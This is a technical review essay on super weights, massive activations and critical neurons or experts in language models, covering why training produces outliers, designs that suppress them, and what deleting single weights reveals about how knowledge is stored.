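Llama 3.2 1B and 3B both collapse without their massive activations, but perplexity did not change when Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each model. There are two possible reasons, and both could apply.

The simpler explanation is that they deleted the wrong weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* applied Yu and colleagues' spike search to Llama 3.2 1B and found four candidates, all in the second layer. All four multiply the same intermediate value, number 1417, and each writes to a different coordinate of the residual stream. With all four deleted, the model responded to a simple equation by endlessly repeating word fragments. Random deletions left its answer unchanged.

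The other possible reason is that several weights each produce a large value, and the model works as long as at least one of those values remains. This is an inference, since neither paper tested it on weights. The main evidence is that the searches for weights and for neurons each found four in this model. If the four critical neurons are the four coordinates that the weights write to, the subset table already comes close to showing that the weights can substitute for one another. But nobody seems to have checked whether the neurons and coordinates match.

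Shared duty alone doesn't explain why perplexity stayed at 11.96 when Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights. Masking any two critical neurons raised perplexity by at least 6%, although the comparison is loose because masking a neuron removes a whole row. The team most likely deleted two weights that had nothing to do with the massive activations. But because of shared duty, deleting the right weights one at a time might also have looked harmless.

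The direct test would be to delete the four weights singly, in pairs, in threes and all together, recording the loss and the massive activations each time. If the weights share one function, the harm should stay modest until the last of them is deleted. If deleting a single one made the model collapse, the shared-function explanation would be wrong for this model. Setting intermediate value 1417 to zero should do about as much harm as deleting all four weights, because they all multiply that value.

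One result may count against this. When Qin and colleagues masked the ten highest-ranked neurons in the up- and gate-projections of Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity rose only to 73.6. If one of the ten controlled value 1417, masking it should have removed all four large values and done far more damage. But Oh and colleagues made Llama 3 8B collapse by removing five neurons at this stage, so such neurons can be critical in a related model.

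The other models that Subramanian and colleagues found unharmed may have different explanations. Gemma 2 9B hardly depended on its massive activations in Owen and colleagues' test, so there is no reason to expect any weight that produces them to be critical. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost its abilities only when Qin and colleagues masked 11 neurons, which suggests that the critical function is spread across several neurons.

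### Critical experts

The router in a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few experts, so most tokens never reach a given expert. Even so, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* found that several of these models depend heavily on particular experts. The paper defines a super expert as one that helps to form the massive activations and whose largest output is both in the top 0.5% of all experts and more than a tenth of the largest output of any expert.

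The team then had the models skip these experts whenever the router selected them. As controls, the team skipped the same number of random experts, drawn either from the whole model or only from the same layers. The table shows the first control, and the second gave almost the same results.

| Model | Super experts | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity without them | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random experts |
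|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 70.2% | 55.0% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 60.3% | 43.9% | 60.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 67.8% | 49.4% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 75.6% | 1.8% | 75.5% |

Accuracy is an average over nine general tests for the first three models and five harder reasoning tests for DeepSeek-R1, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. The choice of tests matters a lot for Qwen3, whose average in reasoning mode fell from 69.4% to 4.0% on a set of hard tests similar to DeepSeek-R1's.

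DeepSeek-R1 is also the clearest case of a collapse that is hard to see from perplexity. Removing its super experts raised its perplexity by a little over half, a smaller increase than in many pruned models, but its score on the AIME math competition fell from 79% to zero. Without their super experts, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 repeated themselves on almost every math problem until they reached the length limit.

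Large outputs alone don't make an expert critical. Some experts in the last layer of Qwen3 also produce extreme values, but skipping three of them raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. Those values come too late to form the massive activations that the middle layers use.

Skipping an expert removes millions of weights, but deleting far fewer can also make a model collapse. Qwen3 was the only mixture-of-experts model that Wesel made incoherent by deleting candidate super weights. With three deleted, one from each of its three super experts, it wrote strings of asterisks and stray words. Wesel concludes that deleting a single weight could do this, but the published outputs come from a model missing all three, so they don't show whether the other two could compensate for the loss of one.

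The three super weights might fail only together, since they lie in consecutive layers and all write to coordinate 940. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, skipping the experts in one layer removed only that layer's contribution to the massive activations. The activations disappeared completely only when the model skipped the experts in all three layers.

Wesel suggests that most mixture-of-experts models lack super weights because training pushes them to spread tokens evenly across experts. Qwen3 balances the load over a much larger batch, which lets its experts specialize more. Wesel says testing this would take expensive training runs. The search may also have missed super weights in the other models. Deleting the candidates left some spikes in the inputs or outputs of down-projections, but never in both at once, so the search could not identify further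 candidates. An output spike without a matching input spike could be the sum of many moderate products rather than the effect of a single critical weight.

The two studies disagree about what Qwen3's super weights do. The super-experts team trained a tool to extract interpretable features from Llama 3.2 1B and found that the features tied to its super weights respond strongly to the end-of-text marker. They suggest this may explain why damaged models never stop writing. But Wesel's damaged Qwen3 often stopped immediately at ordinary sampling settings, because the probability of ending the message had gone up. Since removing super weights can cause either failure, it probably does general damage rather than disabling a specific stopping mechanism.

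### Combining weights and gradients

Searches for spikes find critical parts only if they produce unusually large values. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, use a score that doesn't depend on spikes. For a weight θᵢ and a loss ℓ, it is

WAGᵢ = −θᵢ · ∂ℓ/∂θᵢ

The score measures how much the loss changes when the weight changes by a small percentage. If a weight of 2 has a gradient of −0.3, its score is 0.6, and increasing the weight by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.006. Le Cun and colleagues dropped this first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss. The gradient on a set of coding or math problems may not be zero, so the score can still be informative.

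Datta and colleagues masked the weights with the highest and the lowest scores in three models. In Llama 3.2 3B, masking about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, reduced performance on most tests to nearly zero. Choosing the same number by weight or gradient alone did less harm. With 8,000 weights masked, Qwen3-4B answered a math problem by repeating the name "Greg". The versions masked by weight or gradient alone solved it.

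Weights at both ends of the ranking are critical, which is odd. Deleting a weight changes it by −100%, so if the first-order estimate held for a change that large, the score would equal the predicted rise in loss. Deleting the weights with the most negative scores should then have improved the model. Doing so also caused collapse, so the score seems to identify sensitive weights without predicting the effect of removing them.

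These weights are probably not super weights. It takes over a thousand of them to break a model, and most are in the last layers, whereas most known super weights are in the first few. They may matter for a different reason, such as their direct effect on the choice of the next token.

Datta and colleagues also used the score to protect weights, storing the highest-scoring 5 or 10% of weight groups at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4 bits. Llama 3.2 3B then solved 35.2% of coding problems on average, compared with 29.7% when they chose the groups by weight size and 34.8% with the Optimal Brain Surgeon criterion. The 0.4-point lead over Optimal Brain Surgeon is within the uncertainty of the results. Combining the score with the Optimal Brain Surgeon criterion gave 36.1%.

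The score measures each weight's importance with all the others in place, so it can miss important weights whose role other weights can fill. In Llama 3.2 1B, each of the four critical neurons appears nearly dispensable until the other three are removed.

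## Why training produces outliers, and models without them

Language models begin training with random weights, none of which stands out. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) tracks the weights of Pythia-70m, a small open model, through training. At step 1, the largest weights were about as large as chance predicts. By step 5,000, an isolated weight had reached about 1.0, nearly ten times the 99th percentile of weight sizes, and at the end of training the largest weight was 1.2. Ding found isolated large weights in all eight trained models in the comparison, although size alone does not make a weight critical.

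Researchers have proposed several causes of outliers, which mostly explain different aspects of them. The optimizer may explain why large values line up with single coordinates, and word frequency may explain which tokens carry them. Weight decay affects how large they become, and gradient flow through attention may explain why training favors them.

### Adam and the coordinate axes

The design of a transformer gives no coordinate of the residual stream a special role. Each block reads from the stream through one weight matrix and writes to it through another, so rotating the stream by any angle, and the matrices to match, would not change the predictions. A large feature should therefore be spread over many coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, each would typically hold about 1/36 of the feature's magnitude.

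By contrast, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that 20 to 60 coordinates reached values above 6 in a typical layer of a model of that width with 200 million weights. They tested possible causes using kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 when a vector's entries look like draws from a bell curve and higher when a few entries are extreme.

They first replaced layer normalization with a version that treats all directions alike, and the outliers remained. They then tested whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic caused the outliers. Randomly rotating a trained model's stream barely changed its loss. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks, and it learned as well as the ordinary model. Kurtosis in its stream was almost exactly 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the rotated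 coordinates that the blocks used.

That left Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, as the main suspect. Adam adjusts weight i by an amount proportional to

mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε)

where mᵢ is a running average of the weight's gradient, vᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant. Because each weight has its own divisor, the choice of axes matters. If the first gradient is (1, 0), Adam's step is proportional to (1, 0). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.71, 0.71), but Adam's step is proportional to (1, 1), which is 41% longer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older method whose steps are proportional to the gradient, moves equally far in both cases.

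Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, because they had not trained a model without it. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-weight model once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. This is strong evidence that Adam is the cause, at least in a very small model, but SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

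The result explains why outliers sit in single coordinates, but a token's vector could be very long without any outlier coordinate. If Llama 2 7B's spike of 2,557 were spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each would hold only about 40. RMSNorm would still shrink the rest of the vector, but thousands of weights would each produce a small part of the spike, and deleting one of them would have little effect. Adam may therefore be part of the reason a single weight can be critical. This is an inference from the geometry, since the experiment measured activations and did not test the effect of deleting weights.

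### Common tokens

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) looked for a cause in the training text. In BERT-base, values at the two outlier coordinates, 308 and 381, correlated with a token's frequency in the training text far more strongly than values at random coordinates did. Switching off both coordinates made the model predict common tokens more often and rare ones less often. The model also largely stopped directing attention to separators and punctuation.

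To test whether token frequency was a cause, they trained three versions of a smaller model, BERT-medium, from the same starting weights. The training text for the first had a separator token after every sentence. The text for the second had one only after every 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. For the third, they kept the sentence separators but randomly replaced many common tokens with rare ones. They then switched off outlier coordinates one at a time and measured accuracy on MNLI, a three-way test of how two sentences are related.

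| Training text | Intact | Without the most damaging coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common tokens partly replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The third model depended much less on any one coordinate, as the frequency explanation predicts. But the random replacements also made the model worse, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the difference. The published scores also don't include removing the third model's two outlier coordinates together, which in BERT-base did far more harm than removing either alone.

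The second model fits the frequency explanation less well, because making separators rarer left it more fragile. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that it relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one. Word frequency can't be the only cause of outliers, because they also found outlier coordinates in an image model, and image patches have no word frequencies. Switching off two of those coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on a 100-class test from 92.5% to 84.9%.

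### Training settings and scale

Dettmers and colleagues found that outlier features spread abruptly at about 6.7 billion weights, which made model size look like the cause. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues tested this in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) by training models with 6 billion weights that differed only in their training settings. They measured how much performance fell after rounding weights and activations to 8 bits, which is harder to do well when a model has outliers.

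The largest effects came from weight decay and number format. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Rounding lowered performance by 0.09% with a decay coefficient of 0.1, compared with 1.36% with a coefficient of 0.001. Models trained in fp16, a 16-bit format with a narrow range, were more sensitive to rounding than models trained in bf16, which has a wider range and less precision. In a representative layer, the rounding error of the attention block's inputs was 6.9 times as large with fp16 as with bf16. Limiting the size of gradients reduced sensitivity to rounding, while dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) increased it.

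Ahmadian and colleagues used the best settings to train a model with 52 billion weights. Rounding changed its average score by less than 0.3%, whereas the score of the similar-sized OPT-66B had dropped by about 42% in an earlier test. So a large model does not have to be sensitive to rounding. This is weaker evidence about outliers, because the number of outlier features in these models did not clearly track the damage from rounding. Later experiments also produced massive activations in models trained in bf16, so that format does not prevent them.

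*S2D* (2026) reports that outliers in vision models grow with the scale and length of training. In language models, longer training can have the opposite effect. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848.

### Gradients that gather at the sink

RMSNorm hides most of a token's size from the next block, so it is not obvious why training should make that size enormous. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the answer in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how each activation affected the loss. Attention carries values forward from earlier tokens to later ones, and it carries gradients back along the same routes. For a value vector vₛ at token s,

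gradient at vₛ = Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ

where aₜₛ is the share of attention that token t gives to token s, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at token t.

Suppose 100 later tokens each give the first token half of their attention, and each gₜ has size 1. The first token receives a gradient of size 50 if all these gradients point in the same direction, and about 5 if their directions are unrelated. A token that gets 0.5% of each later token's attention would receive 0.5 or 0.05 in the same two cases. Gradients therefore also collect at an attention sink, which Chen and colleagues call a gradient sink. In the six models they measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

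This is where a large activation could be useful to training. If r is the root-mean-square size of the token's vector and γ_max is the largest of RMSNorm's learned constants in absolute size, then

gradient passed back to the residual stream ≤ (γ_max / r) × gradient arriving at RMSNorm's output

Both gradients are measured by their vector lengths. RMSNorm divides by r, so when r is large, a small change in the vector hardly changes the output, and the gradient shrinks. In the earlier example from Llama 2 7B, the two spikes raise r from 0.5 to 46. If the constants are 1, the limit falls from 2 times the arriving gradient to about 0.02 times.

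The bound shows that massive activations can weaken these gradients, but not that they arise for this reason. Chen and colleagues tested that by giving models another way to weaken the gradients. Their change, V-scale, multiplies each value vector v by

‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is learned for each head. Sink tokens have small value vectors, so this factor is small for them, and most of the gradient passing back through it shrinks too. In a model with 0.3 billion weights, V-scale reduced the typical gradient at the first token from about 40 times the early-token average to 5.6 times. The massive activations became much smaller, while the attention sinks remained.

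V-scale also changes the values the model computes, which could have caused the reduction. As a control, they trained another model with ordinary values in the forward pass and V-scale's gradients in the backward pass. Its massive activations shrank to a similar extent. This is the best evidence for the gradient explanation, although they ran the control only at 0.3 billion weights.

V-scale did little harm to ordinary performance. In a model with 1 billion weights, it lowered accuracy from 51.59% to 51.29% on HellaSwag and from 54.22% to 53.28% on WinoGrande, while some other scores rose. It raised retrieval accuracy from 48.32% to 62.00% when the model had to find one fact among several competing ones in a text of 8,192 tokens. Results on harder searches for a single fact were mixed, and some got worse after quantization.

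Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model to predict only tokens that had at least about 1,000 tokens before them. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 13%, but the largest activation rose to 38,470. This seems hard to reconcile with the idea that sinks create the need for massive activations, because fewer sinks should then bring smaller activations. However, they measured sinks over the first 64 tokens of a text, where this model had never had to make predictions. It may have had strong sinks at the later positions that produced all its gradients.

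### How a massive activation grows and settles

The gradient bound gives a reason why a token's vector would be large but sets no upper limit on its size. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (October 2026), McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos studied what stops the growth. They trained a model with 51 million weights and examined saved training checkpoints of the Pythia models.

In the small model, weight decay largely determined the peak. Suppose that training pushes an activation of size m upward with a force c/m, which weakens as the activation grows, and that weight decay pulls it back with a force λm, where λ is the decay coefficient. Growth stops when the two are equal:

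c/m = λm, so m = √(c/λ)

The peak size is then proportional to λ to the power −1/2, so quadrupling the weight decay halves it. McClendon and colleagues measured an exponent between −0.51 and −0.57, using four weight decay coefficients from 0.05 to 0.4. They chose the form c/m to match this measurement, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm the theory. The biggest activation was also smaller with weight decay in the larger model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, at 3,818 with a coefficient of 0.1 and 12,275 without weight decay.

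Adam also helps keep the activations large. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients that maintain the large coordinates were about a hundredth as strong as weight decay. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which made these small but persistent gradients strong enough to offset the decay.

Which coordinates become massive depends on the random seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices. In the small model, the largest activation was in coordinate 207 with one seed and 263 with another. Three copies of Pythia-410m trained with different seeds had these top three coordinates:

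| Training run | Largest coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default seed | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The leading coordinates emerge early in training. In the default run, the final top three coordinates were ahead by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and stayed ahead. In the small model, the lead passed from coordinate 221 to 308 and then to 207, which held it from about step 5,000 of 40,000.

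So training repeatedly creates the same role, but chance determines which coordinate fills it. Llama 2 7B's super weight has coordinate number 2533, but another run of the same training would probably have used a different one. Qin and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B and its further-trained versions have their critical neurons in the same positions, which also fits the idea that these positions settle early in training.

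The number of massive coordinates also varied between seeds, from one to three. This could affect how much damage removing one of them does, because the others can compensate. In the Pythia study's 410-million-weight model, removing one of the top three coordinates at step 16,000 lowered the average share of attention going to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. By the end of training, these three coordinates accounted for 99% of the squared length of the sink token's vector, up from 55% at step 16,000. Whether a model has one critical weight or several that serve the same function could therefore depend partly on the random seed.

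### Designs that suppress spikes

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-weight models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. The table shows perplexity on C4, the share of heads with a sink and the largest activation.

| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
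| Sandwich normalization, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Attention gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One attention gate for each token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed attention gate for each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |

Sandwich normalization applies a second RMSNorm to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. This limits how much one block can add, because with 4,096 coordinates, no coordinate of RMSNorm's output can exceed 64 before the learned constants are applied. The query-key variant applies the normalization at the block's input only to the attention block's queries and keys.

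DynamicTanh replaces normalization with an S-shaped function that acts on each coordinate separately. A huge value in one coordinate therefore can't weaken the gradients of the others. It also can't shrink their values, so it can't produce the nearly constant vector that sinks use in a standard model. The model with DynamicTanh still formed sinks, evidently by other means.

Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, multiplies attention's output by a factor computed from the current token's vector. When a head has nothing useful to add, its factor can be near zero, so the head doesn't need to attend to a sink. Gating nearly eliminated both sinks and spikes in the 7-billion-weight models. It worked less well when all heads shared one gate, and most sinks remained when the gate values didn't depend on the text.

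None of these changes raised perplexity by more than 0.1, so massive activations are not necessary for a good language model of this size. The small improvements may be noise, since the comparison doesn't include repeated runs with different seeds. Replacing the gated feed-forward block with an older design without a gate left perplexity the same, but the largest activation was still 3,369. Replacing it with a purely linear block reduced the largest activation to 688 but raised perplexity to 12.5.

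There are at least two other approaches. One adds explicit attention biases, as in Sun, Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, a much smaller test than the ones above. The other replaces Adam. According to McClendon and colleagues, *Outlier-Safe Pretraining* (Park and colleagues, 2025) used an optimizer that does not favor individual coordinates to train a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. Avoiding Adam therefore need not be as slow as it was with SGD.

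### Damage and pruning without outliers

Smaller spikes don't prove that a model can survive the loss of any single weight. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not delete weights from their redesigned models or prune them. In the closest experiment, Puccetti and colleagues trained a BERT with fewer common tokens, and it lost at most 2.4 points when they switched off one outlier coordinate. That model was small and already somewhat impaired, so it is a poor guide to a 7-billion-weight model that predicts text as well as the standard one.

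Some critical weights may remain. The DynamicTanh model has sinks in more heads than the standard model, and some of its weights must create them. If only a few do, deleting them could still be disastrous, but Yu and colleagues' search would miss them because it relies on spikes. Sandwich normalization might even create new critical weights. If a single block produced the activation of 520, one of its learned constants would have to be at least 8, and zeroing that constant would remove the block's entire contribution to the coordinate. BERT also normalizes after each block, and the weights known to do the most damage when removed from it are constants of this kind.

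The clearest prediction for pruning is that magnitude pruning should do less harm in a model without very large inputs. BLOOM-176B, trained in bf16, tolerated more magnitude pruning than OPT-175B, trained in fp16, which fits this prediction. Ahmadian and colleagues say the number format is a likely reason BLOOM is easier to quantize, and it could also explain the difference in pruning. But the two models differ in many other ways, including their training text.

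Wanda and SparseGPT already protect weights on large inputs, so removing outliers may help them much less. Results from quantization also suggest caution. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compared versions of a model trained with different optimizers and found that standard measures of outliers did not predict accuracy after quantization. Chen and colleagues found a clear benefit in one demanding case, where a single fixed scale covered all of a layer's activations. At 2,048 tokens, the standard model's retrieval accuracy fell almost to zero, while the V-scale model kept much of its accuracy. When each token had its own scale, both models stayed close to their original accuracy.

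## What the two results say about how knowledge is organized

Removing a single weight, the super weight, can make a model fail, even though that weight doesn't hold essential knowledge. A model's knowledge may be spread thinly over all its weights, but this doesn't follow from the fact that the model still works without half of them.

### Collapse and storage

Removing Llama-7B's super weight reduced its accuracy on ARC-Easy from 75.29% to 39.60%, or about 850 fewer correct answers on the 2,376-question test. Even a bare answer key for 850 four-option questions takes about 1,700 bits. The deleted weight is a single 16-bit number, so it could not have stored those answers.

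The argument can be made exact. Let K be what the model knows, w the deleted weight and W all the other weights. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, and

I(K; W, w) ≤ I(K; W) + 16

The remaining weights therefore contain all but at most 16 bits of the original information. Someone who had lost the value of w could try all 65,536 possibilities and keep the one that gives the lowest perplexity on ordinary text. The model would then work again without relearning any facts, because deleting w had only made the information in the other weights unusable, much as losing a short password makes a large archive unreadable.

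This argument gets weaker as the removed part gets bigger. The four critical neurons in Llama 3.2 1B probably correspond to four rows of weights, whose 32,768 numbers could hold 64 kilobytes, enough for thousands of short facts. Better evidence for this model is that setting its massive activations to their averages does almost no harm, since a constant can't supply a different answer to each question. This evidence applies to the four neurons only if they produce those activations, which is likely but unconfirmed.

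The breadth of the failure also suggests that the cause is not a loss of stored facts. Qin and colleagues saw scores fall to zero on seven benchmarks, which include code generation, instruction following and math as well as factual questions. Losing stored facts should leave some of these abilities partly intact, so their collapse together fits better with the loss of something that every computation needs.

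Damage that disrupts only one behavior can also mislead researchers about what the damaged part does. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an experiment that disabled the transistors of a video-game chip one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, but these transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that have no special connection to any game. The paper therefore calls it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

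*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares memory in brains and language models, likewise warns that a neuron or layer may help to retrieve a memory without storing the whole of it. Better evidence of storage would have to meet more conditions. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, borrow four from neuroscience. For an image classifier's memory of cats, they would be:

- Specificity: the proposed memory trace does nothing when the picture shows something else.
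- Reactivation: it reproduces the internal states that the network normally has for cats.
- Sufficiency: adding it to an untrained network makes that network recognize cats.
- Necessity: removing it takes away the recognition of cats and leaves the other classes alone.

The super weight passes only half of the last test. Its removal takes away the ability in question, along with nearly everything else.

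### Bottlenecks and shared support

Qin and colleagues interpret their critical neurons differently, starting from the neuroscientist Yuri Arshavsky's (2001) proposal that a few influential neurons act as computational bottlenecks in the brain. They argue that down-projections in language models compress many intermediate values into fewer coordinates, so information lost there is unavailable to the rest of the network.

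Compression can't be the whole reason, because it applies to every output of every down-projection, but only a few are critical. Qin and colleagues also argue that the neurons are more than outliers in size, since masking them did the same damage in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. This rules out a rounding problem, but size could still matter, because a value of 1,000 is equally large in all three formats.

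Much of the disagreement depends on how "bottleneck" is defined. If it means a place that information about the text must pass through, replacing its activity with an average should ruin the predictions. Sun and colleagues did this to the four massive activations in Llama 2 7B and the predictions hardly changed, so those activations are not bottlenecks in that sense. They are bottlenecks if the word just means a part that everything else depends on, but that definition doesn't imply that information about the text passes through them.

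The stronger view remains possible because part of the super weight's effect is unexplained. In Yu and colleagues' test, restoring the massive activation repaired only part of the damage, so the super weight's products at other tokens may matter too. These products vary with the text and could carry information about it, even though the weight itself stores none.

To test whether the rest of the super weight's effect also comes from a constant, researchers could keep the massive activation and replace the super weight's product at all other tokens with its average over many texts. If Llama-7B still worked, the constant would be enough. If it failed, later layers must be using the variation in the product, and the super weight would help carry information.

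Work on compression also suggests that the super weight is only part of what makes these matrices fragile. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) approximated a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row. Recovering the super weight took at least 1,500 patterns, and recovering a larger set of critical weights took nearly as many as reproducing the matrix exactly. A layer with no super weight gave a similar result. The paper concludes that restoring the super weight is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the activations.

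### Training only the critical weights

If super weights stored a model's abilities, training them might also be a good way to add new ones. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by training OLMo-1B on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions with most of its weights fixed. In one set of runs, they trained only super-weight positions. In another, they also trained each position's eight neighbors in the matrix.

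For comparison, they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only those two. Each trained number then affects a whole row or column. The table shows accuracy on the test questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Trained part of OLMo-1B | Numbers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
| Super-weight positions | 100 | 25.30% |
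| Super-weight positions | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Super-weight positions and neighbors | about 36,900 | 25.59% |
| Random down-projection positions | 4,096 | 64.18% (one run) |
| LoRA on down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% (one run) |
| LoRA on attention | 2.1 million | 66.88% (one run) |

Training only the super-weight positions destroyed the model's existing abilities, while training the same number of random positions seems to have helped slightly. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a weight can be important without being useful to train on its own. They attribute the collapse to large changes at isolated positions without matching changes in the surrounding weights.

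The learning rate alone may explain why super weights appeared untrainable. Every run used the same rate, and Adam moves weights by similar amounts even when their gradients differ greatly in size. If a weight changes by 0.02, the output shifts by 0.002 when the input is 0.1, but by 8 when the input is 400. A step that is harmless at a random position can therefore be far too large at a super weight. Trying much smaller learning rates would show whether super weights are untrainable or just need smaller steps.

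The term "super weight" also applies only loosely here. OLMo-1B has only two listed super weights, so most of the 100 to 8,192 trained positions must be other large weights.

The positive results are less secure than the collapse. Ten runs of LoRA on attention averaged 62.90%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so the single result of 66.88% is an outlier. The random positions scored 64.18%, which is above that average, and it is unclear which method is better. On OLMo-7B, ten LoRA runs averaged 66.05%, below the untrained model's 73.3%, although a single run had reached 77.3%. The collapse appeared at both model sizes and for every number of positions tried.

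These experiments give little direct evidence about how models store knowledge, because a model would also collapse if training disturbed a constant that all its computations need. The experiments do show that looking for a weight the model can't do without is a poor way to find a place for new knowledge.

### Repairing a single row

The informal repair of OLMo-1B gives better evidence about how knowledge is stored. In that repair, a trained correction to one row undid most of the damage from deleting a super weight. The row has 8,192 entries, so at 16 bits each the correction could hold about 16 kilobytes. Training took 400 steps with two passages each. The correction seems too small and its training too brief to have put back most of what the model knows, so most of that knowledge must have survived in the weights that stayed fixed.

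The correction vector was nearly three times as long as the original row, and their cosine similarity was only 0.13, so they pointed in quite different directions. OLMo-1B can evidently function with more than one version of this row.

The experimenter trained the correction to reproduce the intact model's predictions, which carry more information than ordinary text, so the correction may have learned some things about the test material directly. The experimenter also tested only one model, one deleted weight and one small sample, and did not try to repair the damage through an unrelated row. If that worked equally well, the repair would be stronger evidence that the model is flexible in general than that this row is special.

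The same experiment shows how easily damage to a model's predictions can suggest that a weight stores particular knowledge. The predictions that changed most involved American lobsters, crabs, molluscs and the North Sea, and the experimenter tentatively proposed that the super weight supports a marine feature. But the validation portion of WikiText-2 opens with an article on the European lobster. If the sample included that article, the marine subjects came from the test text, and any badly damaged model might have shown the same pattern.

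### Two ways to survive pruning

Pruning tolerance is ambiguous for a different reason. Imagine two models, each storing 1,000 facts in a million weights. In the distributed model, every fact depends a little on every weight. In the localized model, every fact has ten weights of its own, and the other 990,000 weights do nothing.

If knowledge is localized, deleting the least important half of the weights does no harm because many weights are idle. A model with distributed knowledge can also tolerate the deletion if it can recall each fact without some of the weights that encode it. A score of 7.26 after pruning with Wanda is compatible with either arrangement or a mixture, as is the tendency of pruned models to lose facts from training before they lose the ability to use facts in the prompt.

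Random deletion separates the two models better. If a fact in the localized model needs all ten of its weights, the share of facts that survive is (1 − s)¹⁰ when a fraction s of the weights is deleted:

| Weights deleted at random | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that survive | 90% | 60% | 35% | 11% | 0.1% |

Randomly deleting weights from the distributed model weakens all the facts together, and few disappear until their margins reach zero. In a real language model, random deletion would soon hit a super weight or the weights that multiply an outlier activation. Researchers would have to protect those weights first, or the experiment would measure the loss of support that all the facts share.

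Even then, the average number of surviving facts isn't enough to distinguish localized from distributed storage, because localized facts with backups could also fade slowly. Repeating the deletion with different random weights and recording which facts fail each time would be more informative. If facts are localized, each run should lose a different set, whereas if they are distributed, the same weakly held facts should fail repeatedly. It would also be useful to measure selectivity by deleting the weights that matter most for one fact and then testing hundreds of unrelated facts.

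### The search for individual facts

Researchers have tried to locate facts more directly with causal tracing. They disturb the subject of a prompt, such as the name of a city, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. Then they restore the original activations in one part of the network at a time to see which part brings the answer back.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in the model GPT-J, then compared those locations with the layers where editing the weights could change a fact. The two were essentially unrelated, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little. Being able to change an answer by editing a weight therefore doesn't show that the model stores the answer there, and neither does ruining the answer by removing the weight.

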